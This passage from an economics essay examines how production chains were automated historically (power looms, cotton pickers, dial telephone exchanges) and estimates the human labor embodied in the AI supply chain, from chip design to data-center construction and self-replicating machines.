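Most of a coat's steps happen in different firms, so the argument may not carry over. Kremer's does, at least in theory, because he allowed each stage to be a separate firm that sells to the next. In Demirer and colleagues' model, the time saved comes from skipping checks between steps, and a change of owner is a natural place to check. If three firms each did one of the data scientist's middle steps and every buyer inspected its purchase, no run of unchecked steps could form, and the work would take 35.4 minutes again instead of 15.6.

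Some evidence suggests that quality in one firm affects decisions in another. According to *O-ring production networks*, Turkish firms with skilled workers tend to trade with each other, and firms that gain customers in rich countries hire more skilled workers and buy more from skill-intensive suppliers. In a model fitted to these data, a 5 percent rise in export demand raises the average wage by 1.2 percent, nine times as much as it would if firms chose quality independently.

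Who owns the steps may also affect which ones are automated. Hansman, Hjort and colleagues (2020), in *Vertical Integration, Supplier Behavior, and Quality Upgrading among Exporters*, studied fishmeal producers in Peru. When high quality earned a larger premium, the producers bought more of their suppliers, and those suppliers then took better care of what they delivered. Firms that find inspection and contracts inadequate may therefore merge neighboring stages, which would also let AI work through them without a check in between. Neither study is about automation, so the point about AI is inference.

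Economists disagree about whether AI will make firms smaller or larger. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that AI makes it cheaper to find suppliers and enforce contracts, so firms may shrink, though unevenly, because some data and systems are hard to separate. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes a possible sudden shift from many specialized firms to a few very large ones, since a firm can copy improvements across all its AI agents. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) adds that a buyer may remain accountable for a result whichever firm's AI produced it. Such a buyer has a reason to keep a person checking even where the AI rarely fails.

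This means the hours machines remove at one stage may depend on the stages around it, whereas the usual formula for remaining embodied labor takes each stage's exposure as given. It also suggests that some of the last human work in a chain will be inspection where goods change hands, though this could take very little time per product. If a dozen firms each spent five minutes checking a batch of material for a thousand coats, the checks would add 3.6 seconds of labor to each coat.

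## In what order were past production chains automated?

Past production chains were not automated in any fixed order. In the best-documented cases, decades passed between mechanizing one stage and the next. People at the time could usually say which stage was holding up the rest, but they were much worse at predicting for how long. In some cases, the number of people working at the slow stage grew several times over before machines replaced them.

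### Spinning before weaving

In early eighteenth-century Britain, people spun and wove by hand, mostly at home, and one weaver used the yarn of several spinners. John Kay's flying shuttle, patented in 1733, let weavers work faster. As it spread through the Lancashire cotton trade around the middle of the century, yarn became scarce. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, gives more weight to the growth of the wool trade than to the shuttle. He argues that the wool trade employed more and more women as spinners and pushed up their wages. Other economic historians dispute that spinners were well paid.

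James Hargreaves invented the spinning jenny in the mid-1760s, Richard Arkwright's water frame followed a few years later, and Samuel Crompton built his spinning mule around 1779. In *After the great inventions*, Maw, Solar and colleagues (2022) collected rough contemporary estimates of how many spindles these machines had, which rise from about 350,000 in 1784 to 4.7 million in 1811.

Yarn was now cheap, and weavers were scarce. Allen estimates that Britain had 37,000 cotton handloom weavers in 1780 and 240,000 in 1820. *The Industrial Revolution* quotes William Radcliffe, a manufacturer of the time, who described people turning barns and cart houses into loom shops, and families bringing home 40 to 120 shillings a week.

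Edmund Cartwright suggested in 1784 that a machine could weave. He spent about £30,000 on the idea but never made a profit. William Horrocks patented a loom in 1802 that became profitable with the help of a machine, invented in 1803, that stiffened the lengthwise threads before they went on the loom. The stiffening machine saved so much preparation that one weaver and an assistant could run two looms.

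According to Allen's figures, a standard 29-yard piece of cotton for printing contained 4.63 pounds of yarn and needed 87,696 passes of the shuttle. A good hand weaver averaged 65 passes a minute, including stops, so weaving a piece took 22.5 hours. Harold Catling, who wrote a history of the spinning mule, estimated that turning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took 2,000 hours in about 1780, 300 in about 1795 and 135 in about 1825. His estimates are for finer yarn, which takes longer to spin, so the spinning figures below are upper limits.

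| Date | Spinning yarn for one piece, at most (hours) | Weaving it by hand (hours) | Weaving it by power loom (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1780 | 93 | 22.5 | No power looms |
| About 1795 | 14 | 22.5 | Only experimental looms |
| 1803 | 14 | 22.5 | 20.9 |
| About 1825 | 6 | 22.5 | 9.6 |
| 1842 | 6 | 22.5 | 5.6 |
| 1860 | 6 | 22.5 | 3.7 |

The power-loom column assumes two looms per weaver and leaves out the assistant's labor. By 1795 weaving took more hours than spinning, so a count of labor by stage would have shown that weaving lagged.

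The first commercial power loom saved almost no labor hours. It made money because factories ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day and paid the women who operated it less than hand weavers earned. A forecast based only on hours saved would not have predicted that factories would buy it.

Power looms wove 1 percent of British cotton cloth in 1812, 10 percent in 1820, 55 percent in 1832 and 95 percent in 1845. The number of hand weavers fell to 60,000 by 1845 and 10,000 by 1860. Their real wages fell much earlier, more than halving between 1806 and 1820, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). Power looms still wove very little of the cloth in those years, so they can explain only part of that fall.

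Allen argues that the weavers' earlier prosperity helped bring about the power loom. At the high wages of 1800–1817, a power loom needed to average only about 33 shuttle passes a minute to compete with hand weaving, and Horrocks's averaged 35. If weavers' wages had been as low relative to building laborers' wages as they were around 1770, a power loom would have needed to average about 70. Looms did not reach that speed until about 1820, and Allen doubts that anyone would have paid for the extra development.

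The history of Irish linen supports the argument. Power looms needed only small changes to weave linen, but weavers in Ulster earned about a shilling a day, and manufacturers there still used hand looms in the 1840s. Power looms began to spread after the Famine reduced the workforce and wages rose. This is only one comparison, however. Adoption was also slow even then because the looms needed more adjustment.

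### Hand and machine methods in the 1890s

In 1894 Congress asked the US Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, to investigate how machinery affected labor and costs. For each of 672 products, his agents found one producer who used hand methods and another who used machines. They listed every task, the time it took, the tools and any source of power. The results appeared in 1899 as *Hand and Machine Labor*, and Wright thought them too complicated to combine into totals.

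More than a century later, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019), in *"Automation" of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*, digitized the report and analyzed 610 of the manufactured products. On average, machine methods took about a seventh of the time. The agents had matched hand tasks to machine tasks, which shows what became of the work:

| What happened to the task | Share of hand tasks | Share of machine tasks | Share of these machine tasks that used steam |
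|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed the same, with or without power | 67% | 46% | 44% |
| Split into several tasks | 13% | 15% | 56% |
| Merged with others into one task | 11% | 4% | 76% |
| Several tasks became several different ones | 4% | 2% | 59% |
| Disappeared | 4% | | |
| New | | 33% | 36% |

Even in the machine shops, steam or water power drove only about 48 percent of tasks. For the same task, using steam was associated with a 57 to 68 percent cut in time, depending on the estimate. But a later article, *Mechanization Takes Command?* (Atack, Margo and Rhode, 2022), attributed no more than about a third of the overall difference in time to powered machinery. A finer division of labor and larger production runs also mattered.

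About 15 percent of the new tasks were tending the steam engine and its boiler. About 20 percent were supervising and inspecting, because no single worker made the whole product and somebody had to check it.

Atack and colleagues conclude that new tasks added more work than vanished tasks had taken, because new tasks made up 16 percent of the time in machine production and vanished tasks only 3 percent of the time in hand production. But these are shares of very different totals. If a product took 100 hours by hand and 14 by machine, the vanished tasks took 3 hours and the new ones about 2.2. Manufacturing employment grew because output grew so much, not because new tasks added more hours per product than vanished tasks had taken.

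A pair of men's laced shoes took 72 tasks to make by hand and 173 in a factory, 80 of which used steam power. A shoemaker spent 54 minutes per pair carving a last, the wooden form on which he built the shoe. The factory bought lasts from a specialist and used them for thousands of pairs. The agents counted only the factory's own hours, so they left out the work of the last maker, the machine builder and the coal miner. The sevenfold saving is therefore a saving in direct labor only, and embodied labor must have fallen by less.

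*Hand and Machine Labor* gives the order in which workers did the tasks but not the years in which machines took them over. Histories of the shoe trade supply some dates. Sewing machines stitched uppers from the 1850s and soles from the 1860s. Lasting, in which a worker stretched the upper tightly over a foot-shaped form called a last, remained handwork until Jan Matzeliger patented a successful machine in 1883.

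A shoemaking task's position in the sequence did not reliably predict whether it used power. Near the start, workers still cut out the parts with knives and scissors, while steam drove the heel-nailing and buffing machines near the end. Kremer argued that mistakes are more costly late in production, which would suggest the opposite pattern if the machines were less reliable than people.

### Plowing before picking

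Growing cotton in the American South required plowing and planting, then thinning and weeding (which farmers called chopping), and finally picking. Tractors that could work between rows, such as International Harvester's Farmall of 1924, greatly reduced the number of people needed to plow and cultivate. They spread on large plantations in the 1930s, partly because federal payments for planting less cotton gave landowners cash to buy them.

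Picking was much harder to mechanize, because cotton ripens over several weeks and a machine has to take the open bolls without wrecking the plant. The first American patent for a cotton picker dates from 1850. John and Mack Rust demonstrated a working machine in Mississippi in 1936, and International Harvester began selling its own in the 1940s. Machines harvested less than a tenth of the American crop in 1950, about half in 1960 and nearly all of it by 1970.

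A good worker picked about 20 pounds an hour, and an early machine about 1,000. A bale takes roughly 1,400 pounds of cotton with the seeds still in, so picking it took 70 hours by hand and less than an hour and a half by machine. On one Mississippi plantation in 1944, picking a bale cost $39.41 by hand and $5.26 by machine. The Department of Agriculture estimated the labor at all stages of growing a bale:

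| Period | Hours per bale |
|---|---|
| 1910–14 | 276 |
| 1935–39 | 209 |
| 1945–49 | 146 |
| 1955–59 | 74 |
| 1965–69 | 30 |

The need for pickers also slowed the use of tractors. Most plantation workers were sharecroppers, families who farmed a plot for part of the crop and stayed all year. The economic historian Warren Whatley argued that a planter who plowed by tractor had no work to offer these families in spring, and so risked having nobody to pick in the fall. On this view, the need for hand picking kept people employed at stages that machines could already do, an effect that an exposure score for plowing would have missed.

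Many planters who bought tractors replaced sharecroppers with day laborers hired only for chopping and picking. The number of sharecroppers fell from about 776,000 in 1930 to 541,000 in 1940. Unlike weavers, cotton workers did not become more numerous before picking was mechanized. Many left for better-paid work in cities. The economists Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev attributed about four fifths of the later decline in hand picking to higher wages elsewhere and the rest to cheaper machines. As picking machines spread, weeding became the largest remaining hand job, until herbicides replaced most of it in the 1950s and 1960s.

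### The telephone exchange

Early telephone calls went through an operator, who connected the two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, installed its first dial exchange in 1919 and replaced its last manual one in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, used company archives, newspapers and census records to find out why the switch to automatic exchanges took so long.

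AT&T did not automate switching sooner partly because the early equipment was not good enough. It tested automatic switches in the early 1900s and found that they saved little money and gave no better service than operators. Its engineers needed another decade to match operators on speed and accuracy. In 1917 they recommended the technology for large cities and expected it to cut the need for operators by 70 to 80 percent.

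The rest of the business also depended on operators, who timed calls for billing, helped lost callers and handled emergencies. To replace them, AT&T had to change its telephones, directories, accounts and buildings, teach customers to dial, and get regulators to approve new rates. Telephone numbers began with the name of an exchange, which customers could not dial until an engineer had the idea of printing letters next to the digits.

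Feigenbaum and Gross express this in a simple model. A firm saves money when it automates a task, but loses something if the connected tasks are still manual. If the loss exceeds the saving, automating the central task alone is unprofitable, however cheap the machine is. The firm is better off waiting until it can afford to change everything together. Demirer and colleagues make a similar argument about AI, but in their case the gain comes from having fewer checks between steps.

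Once AT&T knew how to automate telephone switching, market size determined where it did so first. Manual switching became much more complicated as cities grew, because a network with n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, or more than a billion for 45,000 subscribers. A small town could manage with a few operators. By 1940, dial service had reached at least part of 98 percent of the 50 largest cities in the sample, 31 percent of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 percent of the smaller ones.

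The labor saving appeared slowly in the industry's totals. Telephone companies employed 15.5 people per million calls in 1902, 12.0 in 1917 and 9.9 in 1937, when about half of AT&T's telephones had dials. Women, most of them operators, accounted for 7.8 of the 12.0 in 1917 and 6.1 of the 9.9 in 1937. Long-distance calls needed operators for decades more. Leontief (1979), in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, wrote that a million such calls had taken several thousand operators thirty years earlier and now took a few dozen. He gave no period for the million calls, but the figures make sense only if it was a day.

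Some of the operators' work did not disappear. Callers now looked up and dialed numbers themselves, which is labor that no employment table records.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that the number of young women working as telephone operators fell abruptly, by 50 to 80 percent, after a city switched to dial. Later generations of young women found other work, mostly in offices and restaurants, but operators who lost their jobs were more likely to leave the workforce or move to lower-paid occupations.

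### Rosenberg and Hughes on lagging stages

The economist Nathan Rosenberg argued in a 1969 article that inventors choose which problems to work on partly because production processes are linked. An improvement in one process exposes the limits of its neighbor, which then attracts inventors. He called such pressures "focusing devices." The wish to save money could not explain the choice, he argued, because firms always want lower costs. Around 1900, for example, new steel alloys let cutting tools run much faster, but existing machine tools were too weak to use them, so engineers had to redesign the gears, motors and frames. Strikes could also direct inventors to a particular problem. Richard Roberts developed his self-acting mule after manufacturers asked for a machine that would free them from striking spinners.

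Thomas Hughes described something similar in *Networks of Power* (1983), his history of electricity supply. He used the military term "reverse salient," a section of an advancing front that has fallen behind the rest, for the lagging part of a technological system. Engineers turn the lagging part into a set of specific problems and try to solve them. If they can't do so within the system, a rival system may replace it, as alternating current did when direct current proved too expensive to send over long distances. Hughes's systems include organizations, finance and law as well as machines, so any of these can be the lagging part.

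British cotton seems to fit Rosenberg's account only in part. Faster weaving put pressure on spinning, and faster spinning then put pressure on weaving. Inventors did turn to the lagging stage, but they also kept improving spinning after it had pulled ahead. From 1,465 newspaper advertisements for spinning machines between 1780 and 1835, Maw and colleagues concluded that the larger productivity gains came after the great inventions, as the machines got bigger and faster and needed fewer workers. Much of this happened during a shortage of weavers. Irish linen is a harder case for Rosenberg, because weaving lagged there for years even though a suitable machine was available across the sea.

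Inventors can work on a lagging stage for decades without automating it. They worked on cotton-picking machines for most of a century before one sold in any numbers. This work began more than seventy years before the row-crop tractor, so the tractor could not have prompted it.

Hughes's version fits the telephone better than Rosenberg's. As the network grew, switching began to hold it back, and AT&T studied automatic equipment almost continuously from 1907. Many of the problems its engineers solved concerned billing, numbering and customers' habits, which Hughes would have counted as parts of the system. The original invention, however, owed little to any bottleneck. Strowger is said to have invented the automatic switch because the local operator, a competitor's wife, was diverting his calls.

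Both ideas are easy to confirm in hindsight. Almost any chain has a slowest stage at a given moment, and if someone later invents a machine for it, a historian can say that the lag attracted the invention. A fair test would identify the lagging stages first, then count later inventions in those stages and in the others. *Hand and Machine Labor* cannot support this test because it has no dates for individual tasks.

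### Chains that never finished

Historians mostly write about mechanization that succeeded, and this biases any estimate of how long a lagging stage lasts. Wright's agents could include a product only if someone made it by machine, so products that machines still could not make in the 1890s are missing from the data.

Clothing production is an example of a partly automated chain. Machines have spun and woven most cloth since the nineteenth century, and sewing machines have been on sale since the 1850s. But people still guide the cloth through the machine for almost all garments, because fabric bends and slips. People also still pick most fresh strawberries by hand, although tractors have prepared the fields for about a century.

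Leaving out tasks whose automation is unfinished can greatly change an estimate of how long automation takes. Machines did half the weaving about 60 years after the water frame, half the cotton picking about 36 years after the row-crop tractor, and half the telephone switching about 47 years after Strowger's invention, a median lag of about 47 years. Adding sewing and strawberry picking, with unfinished lags of at least 170 and 100 years, raises the median to about 60. The average of all five can't be calculated until the two unfinished lags end. The five cases are not a random sample, and their starting points are not strictly comparable, so neither median is a forecast.

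There is also a bias in the other direction, because historians have little to explain when machines took over a stage quickly. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that farmers quickly adopted hybrid seed corn where it suited local conditions, since they could plant it without changing much else.

### What a forecaster could have known

In all three cases with good dates, somebody had picked out the lagging stage long before machines did half of its work.

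| Lagging stage | Early attempt to mechanize it | Machines do half the work | Employment in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaving cotton | 1784 | About 1832 | Hand weavers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820 |
| Picking cotton | 1850 | About 1960 | Sharecroppers declined from 1930, and day laborers partly replaced them |
| Switching telephone calls | 1889 | About 1936 | Operators rose to about 190,000 in 1930 |

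The interval from the early attempt to the halfway point was about 48 years for weaving, 110 for picking and 47 for switching. Someone who knew in 1850 that picking would be the hard part of growing cotton to mechanize could not have predicted from that whether a machine would take ten years or a hundred.

Even people who could see the machines working misjudged how fast they would spread. In 1940, Rose Sullivan told a congressional hearing that telephone service would be completely mechanized "in a few years." About 60 percent of AT&T's telephones already had dials, but the company took another 38 years to convert the rest.

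Costs predicted where a machine would spread next better than they predicted when one would be invented. Irish weavers' low pay explains why power looms reached Ulster late. City size predicted fairly well whether AT&T had automated a city's telephone switching by 1940. Forecasters at the time could have obtained such information, but only after a usable machine had appeared.

Employment was a poor warning sign of automation. Mechanized spinning created so much demand for weavers that their numbers grew more than sixfold, and the number of hand weavers was still near its peak around 1820, about eighteen years after Horrocks patented his power loom. Telephone operators held 1.9 percent of American women's jobs in 1920 and 2.1 percent in 1930, when nearly a third of AT&T's telephones already had dials. In both cases, the growth was one of the reasons to automate. A shortage of weavers made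 even a slow power loom worth using, and AT&T feared that it would eventually need almost every young woman in the cities as an operator.

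## How much human labor does the AI supply chain need?

There seems to be no published estimate of the labor embodied in AI services. The few available figures suggest that building and running data centers takes little labor relative to their revenue. There is almost no evidence of how much labor goes into chips and models.

The human labor needed to supply AI is part of the labor embodied in every product made with it. Cloth from a power loom embodied the work of machine builders and coal miners, and a coat from a factory that uses AI likewise embodies the work of people who design chips, wire data centers and run power stations. If few such people are needed, machines can take over work elsewhere without creating much new work further back in the chain.

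### When England stopped depending on land

AI could make the economy grow much faster if AI services, including those performed by robots, made up most of the economy and required very little labor throughout their supply chain. Suppose that $100 of AI services embodied an hour of work. A country that could spare 100 million workers for 2,000 hours a year could then produce at most $20 trillion of these services annually. If $100 of services embodied one minute of work, the limit would be $1,200 trillion. Hardly anyone has measured this labor, though many people track how fast AI spending is growing.

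The best-documented precedent is England's falling dependence on land. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used wages and population to estimate English productivity from 1250 to 1870. Their simplest model is

wage = (1 − α) × A × (Z/L)^α

where A is productivity, Z is the amount of land, L is the number of workers and α is the importance of land in production. More workers on the same land means lower wages. Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved the population and wages rose. By 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, so productivity had hardly changed. After that, wages and population began to rise together. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that productivity did not grow at all before 1600, grew 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and grew 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860.

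α fell after 1760. In a competitive market, α equals land's share of income, so if output triples while rents rise by half, α halves. English rents rose only modestly, while the workforce and the stock of capital grew much faster. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the fall to steam power, because coal supplied energy without using much land. If α is 0.5, doubling the workforce on the same land raises output by 41 percent, but if α is 0.1, it raises output by 87 percent. They credit the fall in α with much of the faster growth of the Industrial Revolution.

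Labor is now the scarce input, and AI might relieve that scarcity as coal relieved the scarcity of land. The English case shows that escaping a scarce input can speed up growth even if productivity improves slowly. It is a weaker guide to how fast an AI economy might grow, since 5 percent a decade is only about half a percent a year. Coal also replaced land mainly as a source of energy, while people do thousands of kinds of work. The English episode is also weaker evidence than many suppose that new technology takes income from workers, because Bouscasse and colleagues attribute the stagnation of wages in the late eighteenth century to rapid population growth, not to owners of capital keeping the gains.

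### The record low in labor's share

Falling land rents relative to output revealed that land was losing importance. The equivalent sign for labor would be a falling labor share.

In the second quarter of 2025, the US labor share was 54.6 percent, only slightly below its 2020s average of 55.6 percent, according to Fortune (2026). A year later it had reached its record low of 52.8 percent. Its average in the 1980s was 62.4 percent, according to S&P Global (2026). By another measure, employee compensation was 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

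The remark is therefore out of date, but the recent fall owes more to prices than to machines. The labor share equals

hourly pay ÷ (price of output × output per hour)

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that hourly pay in American business rose 3.5 percent over the year to mid-2026, output per hour 2.1 percent and prices 4.7 percent. Together these changes imply a relative fall of about 3.2 percent in the labor share, which almost exactly matches its drop from 54.6 to 52.8 percent. If prices had risen only 2.0 percent, as they had the year before, and pay had still risen 3.5 percent, the share would have fallen only to about 54.3 percent. Total hours worked rose slightly, and nonfarm productivity grew 2.2 percent, about its average since 1947, so the economy was not shedding labor unusually fast.

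Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, says the productivity gains behind the longer decline largely predate the AI boom (Roytburg, 2026, *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*). He points to a decade of older automation, restrained hiring after the pandemic, and gains concentrated in a few firms, and blames oil prices for the recent inflation. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, found that the fall since the pandemic resembles earlier ones. Haver Analytics, a data company, calculates a drop from 69 to 61 percent between 2000 and 2022, excluding production taxes. It says a further fall caused by AI "hasn't happened yet," though its data end in early 2026.

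AI may still have contributed through profits. Baker (2026) calculates in *Surprise! Profit Share Hits Another Record High* that profits in computers and electronics rose 303 percent between 2019 and mid-2026, while nominal GDP rose 53.5 percent. Fossil fuel profits rose 590 percent.

The national figure is a poor guide to the AI supply chain because much of that chain is abroad. Roytburg reports that net American imports of large computers, mostly AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion in mid-2026, up from about $50 billion through 2023. The US labor share does not include the pay of the people who made them.

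### The stages and the missing figures

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) traces AI production from chip design to the sale of AI services. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* covers the chip industry and its suppliers in more detail. Neither counts workers, but *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts those in construction.

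| Stage | Best available figure | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model development | Staff and computing are the labs' largest costs | Hours or pay per dollar of revenue |
| Chip design | Thousands of engineers and years of work per design | Designers' pay per dollar of chips |
| Chip fabrication | Plants cost tens of billions of dollars | Any labor figure |
| Chipmaking equipment | One company makes the most advanced lithography machines | Any labor figure, including for its suppliers |
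| Data-center construction | 5 person-years on site per megawatt | Labor in the materials and equipment |
| Power | 6 person-years on site per megawatt of new generation, and 0.05 for transmission | Labor in fuel, turbines and running the plants |
| Operation and maintenance | All operating costs equal 2 to 3 percent of rental income | Labor's part of those costs |

The entries use different units and leave out the stages likely to need the most engineers, so adding them up would not give a total for the chain.

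The available figures allow rough limits on the labor needed. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the land, building, wiring and cooling. If the rack needs 0.15 megawatts of data-center capacity, construction would take 0.75 person-years on CSIS's figures. At $100,000 a year, the middle of the range CSIS gives for experienced data-center electricians, that labor would cost $75,000, less than 2 percent of the total. Building a power plant to supply the rack would take another 0.9 person-years.

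Running the rack takes even less labor. Cloud companies quote $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year to rent one, and electricity, maintenance, networking and other operating costs come to about $0.2 million. Even if those costs were all wages, they would be at most 3 percent of the rent.

For chips, the only limit comes from profits. The OECD puts the gross margin of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, at over 70 percent, so less than 30 cents of each dollar of revenue pays for producing what it sells. Those 30 cents must cover the wages, materials, equipment and profits of the fabrication plants, memory makers and assemblers. Nvidia pays its chip designers out of the other 70 cents.

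### High profits can hide work

A small labor share in this chain could mean that AI takes little work to produce, or that its sellers charge far more than it costs them. The rack shows how large the second effect could be. If the rack lasts five years, its $4.5 million cost comes to $0.9 million a year, and operating costs bring the total to $1.1 million. The quoted rent is six to nine times that, and the multiple would be higher if Nvidia's profit were subtracted from the hardware cost. If the workers behind the rack receive $200,000 a year, they get 3 percent of a $6.6 million rent. They would get 18 percent for the same work if competition pushed the rent down to cost.

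Such high rents may not last. The calculation also assumes that the rack is always in use and that customers pay list prices, though many large customers negotiate their own. But the example shows why a forecaster should count hours per unit of computing. The hours required, not the profits, limit how many data centers a given workforce can build. Counting hours also avoids understating the work done in Mexico and Vietnam, which supply many of the servers and have much lower wages.

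### Researchers do the work once

A lab's researchers develop a model once, and it can then answer any number of requests, so the labor per answer depends on how much people use the model. Suppose 1,000 people work for a year, or 2 million hours, on a model. If it answers a billion requests before a new model replaces it, each answer embodies 7.2 seconds of their work. If it answers 100 billion, each embodies less than a tenth of a second. The same applies to chip designers' labor, but new AI chips come out every year or two, so the labor on each design is spread over only a short period of use.

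How to count researchers' labor depends on the question. To estimate how many more workers it takes to double the number of answers, a forecaster should leave researchers out, because the existing model can produce the extra answers. To estimate the labor embodied in AI over several years, the forecaster should spread the researchers' hours over everything their models produce, as Ricardo spread a shipbuilder's work over the ship's cargoes. This total should include the hours of researchers at rival labs that develop similar models. National accounts record research as investment, so the standard input-output tables leave out researchers' labor, along with the labor of building machines.

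The AI sector can grow without adding researchers. The same staff could support a sector a hundred times larger, although better models would still depend on them until AI could do the research itself.

### Software and electricians

Model development is probably the stage where AI already does the largest share of the work, since much of it is programming and analysis, the work businesses most often give to Claude. Fabrication plants and data centers employ few people relative to their cost, but they could still be hard to automate fully if the remaining technicians do the hardest jobs.

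Construction is the stage most clearly short of workers. An AI data center takes about 1,800 hours of electricians' work per megawatt, compared with 200 to 400 for a traditional office building. CSIS estimates that AI will require between 63,000 and 140,000 more skilled tradespeople in the United States by 2030 than normal growth would supply. The upper figure assumes a boom on the scale of electrification. Both figures are scenarios rather than predictions, and CSIS had already cut its projection of the power needed in the high case from 80 to 50 gigawatts.

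Training more people takes time. An electrician's apprenticeship lasts four to five years, and the best potential teachers can earn $80,000 to $120,000 on site but only $50,000 to $70,000 in a classroom. A shortage of electricians can leave hundreds of millions of dollars of equipment idle, even though their wages are a small part of a data center's cost. In September 2026, Roytburg quoted a manager in Chicago who told the Federal Reserve that construction and manufacturing would be in recession without data centers.

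Much of this demand comes from rapid expansion. If data centers last 15 years, keeping their number constant requires rebuilding one fifteenth of them each year. Doubling the number in a year takes 16 times as much construction. The supply of electricians therefore limits how fast the AI sector can grow more than how large it can eventually become. If growth slowed, the same number of workers could maintain a much larger stock of data centers. But the argument for explosive growth depends on the sector continuing to expand quickly, so it also depends on a fall in the labor needed for construction.

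### Machines that make machines

In the extreme case, machines do every stage of making more machines, from mining to final assembly. The machines' embodied labor is then zero, and the size of the workforce does not limit how many there can be.

Suppose there are a million such machines, and each can build one more every year. If they need no help, their number doubles annually. Now suppose that each new machine needs some human work, and that 2 million people can provide 4 billion hours a year. This table ignores wear:

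| Year | No human work (millions) | 10 hours per machine (millions) | 100 hours per machine (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 8 | 256 | 256 | 144 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 912 | 224 |

If each machine takes 100 hours of human labor, people can help build only 40 million a year. Growth is exponential until year six, and then the stock rises by 40 million a year. Cutting the hours by a factor of ten delays this change by a little over three years. Even a small amount of human labor therefore limits growth, but if the hours per machine keep falling fast enough, the chain could grow almost as if it needed no human labor.

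Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note from Forethought, argue that the economy could reach this case in stages. At first, AI would direct human workers, for example by watching them through phone cameras and giving advice. This might increase physical output about tenfold, as workers performed better, firms were run better and office workers moved to manual jobs. Robots would then replace the manual workers, and a network of factories would make all the parts for more robots and factories. Eventually, machines might build things at a microscopic scale and double in number within days or weeks.

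Davidson and Hadshar estimate the starting speed in two ways. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so if all of that output were new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might reduce this to a year. The second estimate assumes a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year, because it never sleeps and works faster than an average person. It would pay for itself in five months. After allowing for the cost of building new factories quickly and for savings on human staff, they again arrive at about a year. They say the real doubling time is more likely to be a few years than months or decades. The world's stock of industrial robots most recently took six years to double.

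The manufacturing estimate covers only one stage of the value chain. Factories buy ore, electricity and transport from industries with their own equipment, which a closed system also has to reproduce. If 60 cents of each dollar of machinery came from manufacturing, and the other 40 cents from industries that needed $4 of capital for each dollar of value they added per year, the doubling time would be almost three years instead of two. Those proportions are invented, but the input-output tables could supply real ones. Human workers also produced part of the value added, so the robots that replaced them would add to the capital that has to double.

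The larger objection is that a single stage can slow the rest. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that if one kind of equipment got cheaper more slowly than robots, it could limit growth. Chipmaking is an obvious candidate because AI-controlled robots need advanced chips. According to the OECD, every maker of AI chips depends on lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch company with a vast and complex network of suppliers. A closed system would have to include ASML and all of those suppliers. It would also need robots that match people at every physical task, whereas Anthropic found that current robots are rarely cheaper than people.

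Davidson and Hadshar doubt that raw materials will be the limit. They argue that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes. England's experience with land only partly supports them. Coal eventually relieved the land shortage, but for centuries before that, the fixed supply of land held down wages whenever the population grew.

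## How can a date be put on the automation of a chain?

When a whole chain will be automated depends on when each of its stages will be. For each stage, that depends on when machines can do the work, when they can do it more cheaply than people, and how long firms then take to switch. The evidence on when machines can do the work is good and improving for desk work, but there is much less of it for physical work. The history of adoption suggests that firms can take decades to switch.

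### Adding dates to the formula

Let eᵢ(t) be the share of stage i's hours that machines have taken over by date t. It is the product of three shares:

eᵢ(t) = (share of hours machines can do) × (share of those they do more cheaply than people) × (share of those firms have handed over)

If machines can do 90 percent of a stage's hours, are cheaper for half of those, and firms have handed over a fifth of the work that would pay, eᵢ(t) is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 9 percent. Remaining embodied labor then becomes a function of time:

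ρⱼ(t) = [1 − e₁(t)]l₁L₁ⱼ + [1 − e₂(t)]l₂L₂ⱼ + … + [1 − eₙ(t)]lₙLₙⱼ

Suppose that, in the three-industry example, machines take over all the work of the last stage in year 5, of machine building in year 15 and of materials in year 25. These dates are invented. The last column shows how far output could rise if inputs stay in fixed proportions and displaced workers move to the stages that still need people.

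| Period | Stages that need people | Hours per finished good | Share of original hours | Ceiling on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before year 5 | All three | 0.519 | 100% | 1 |
| Years 5 to 15 | Machines, materials | 0.219 | 42% | 2.4 times |
| Years 15 to 25 | Materials | 0.095 | 18% | 5.5 times |
| After year 25 | None | 0 | 0% | Not limited by labor |

Changing one date at a time shows how each stage affects the result. If the last stage is automated in year 12 instead of year 5, embodied labor halves in year 12, but full automation still comes in year 25. If materials take until year 40, labor still halves in year 5, but people remain necessary for 15 more years, and the ceiling stays at 5.5 times throughout those years. If materials are automated by year 10, full automation comes in year 15 rather than year 10, because machine building is then the slowest stage.

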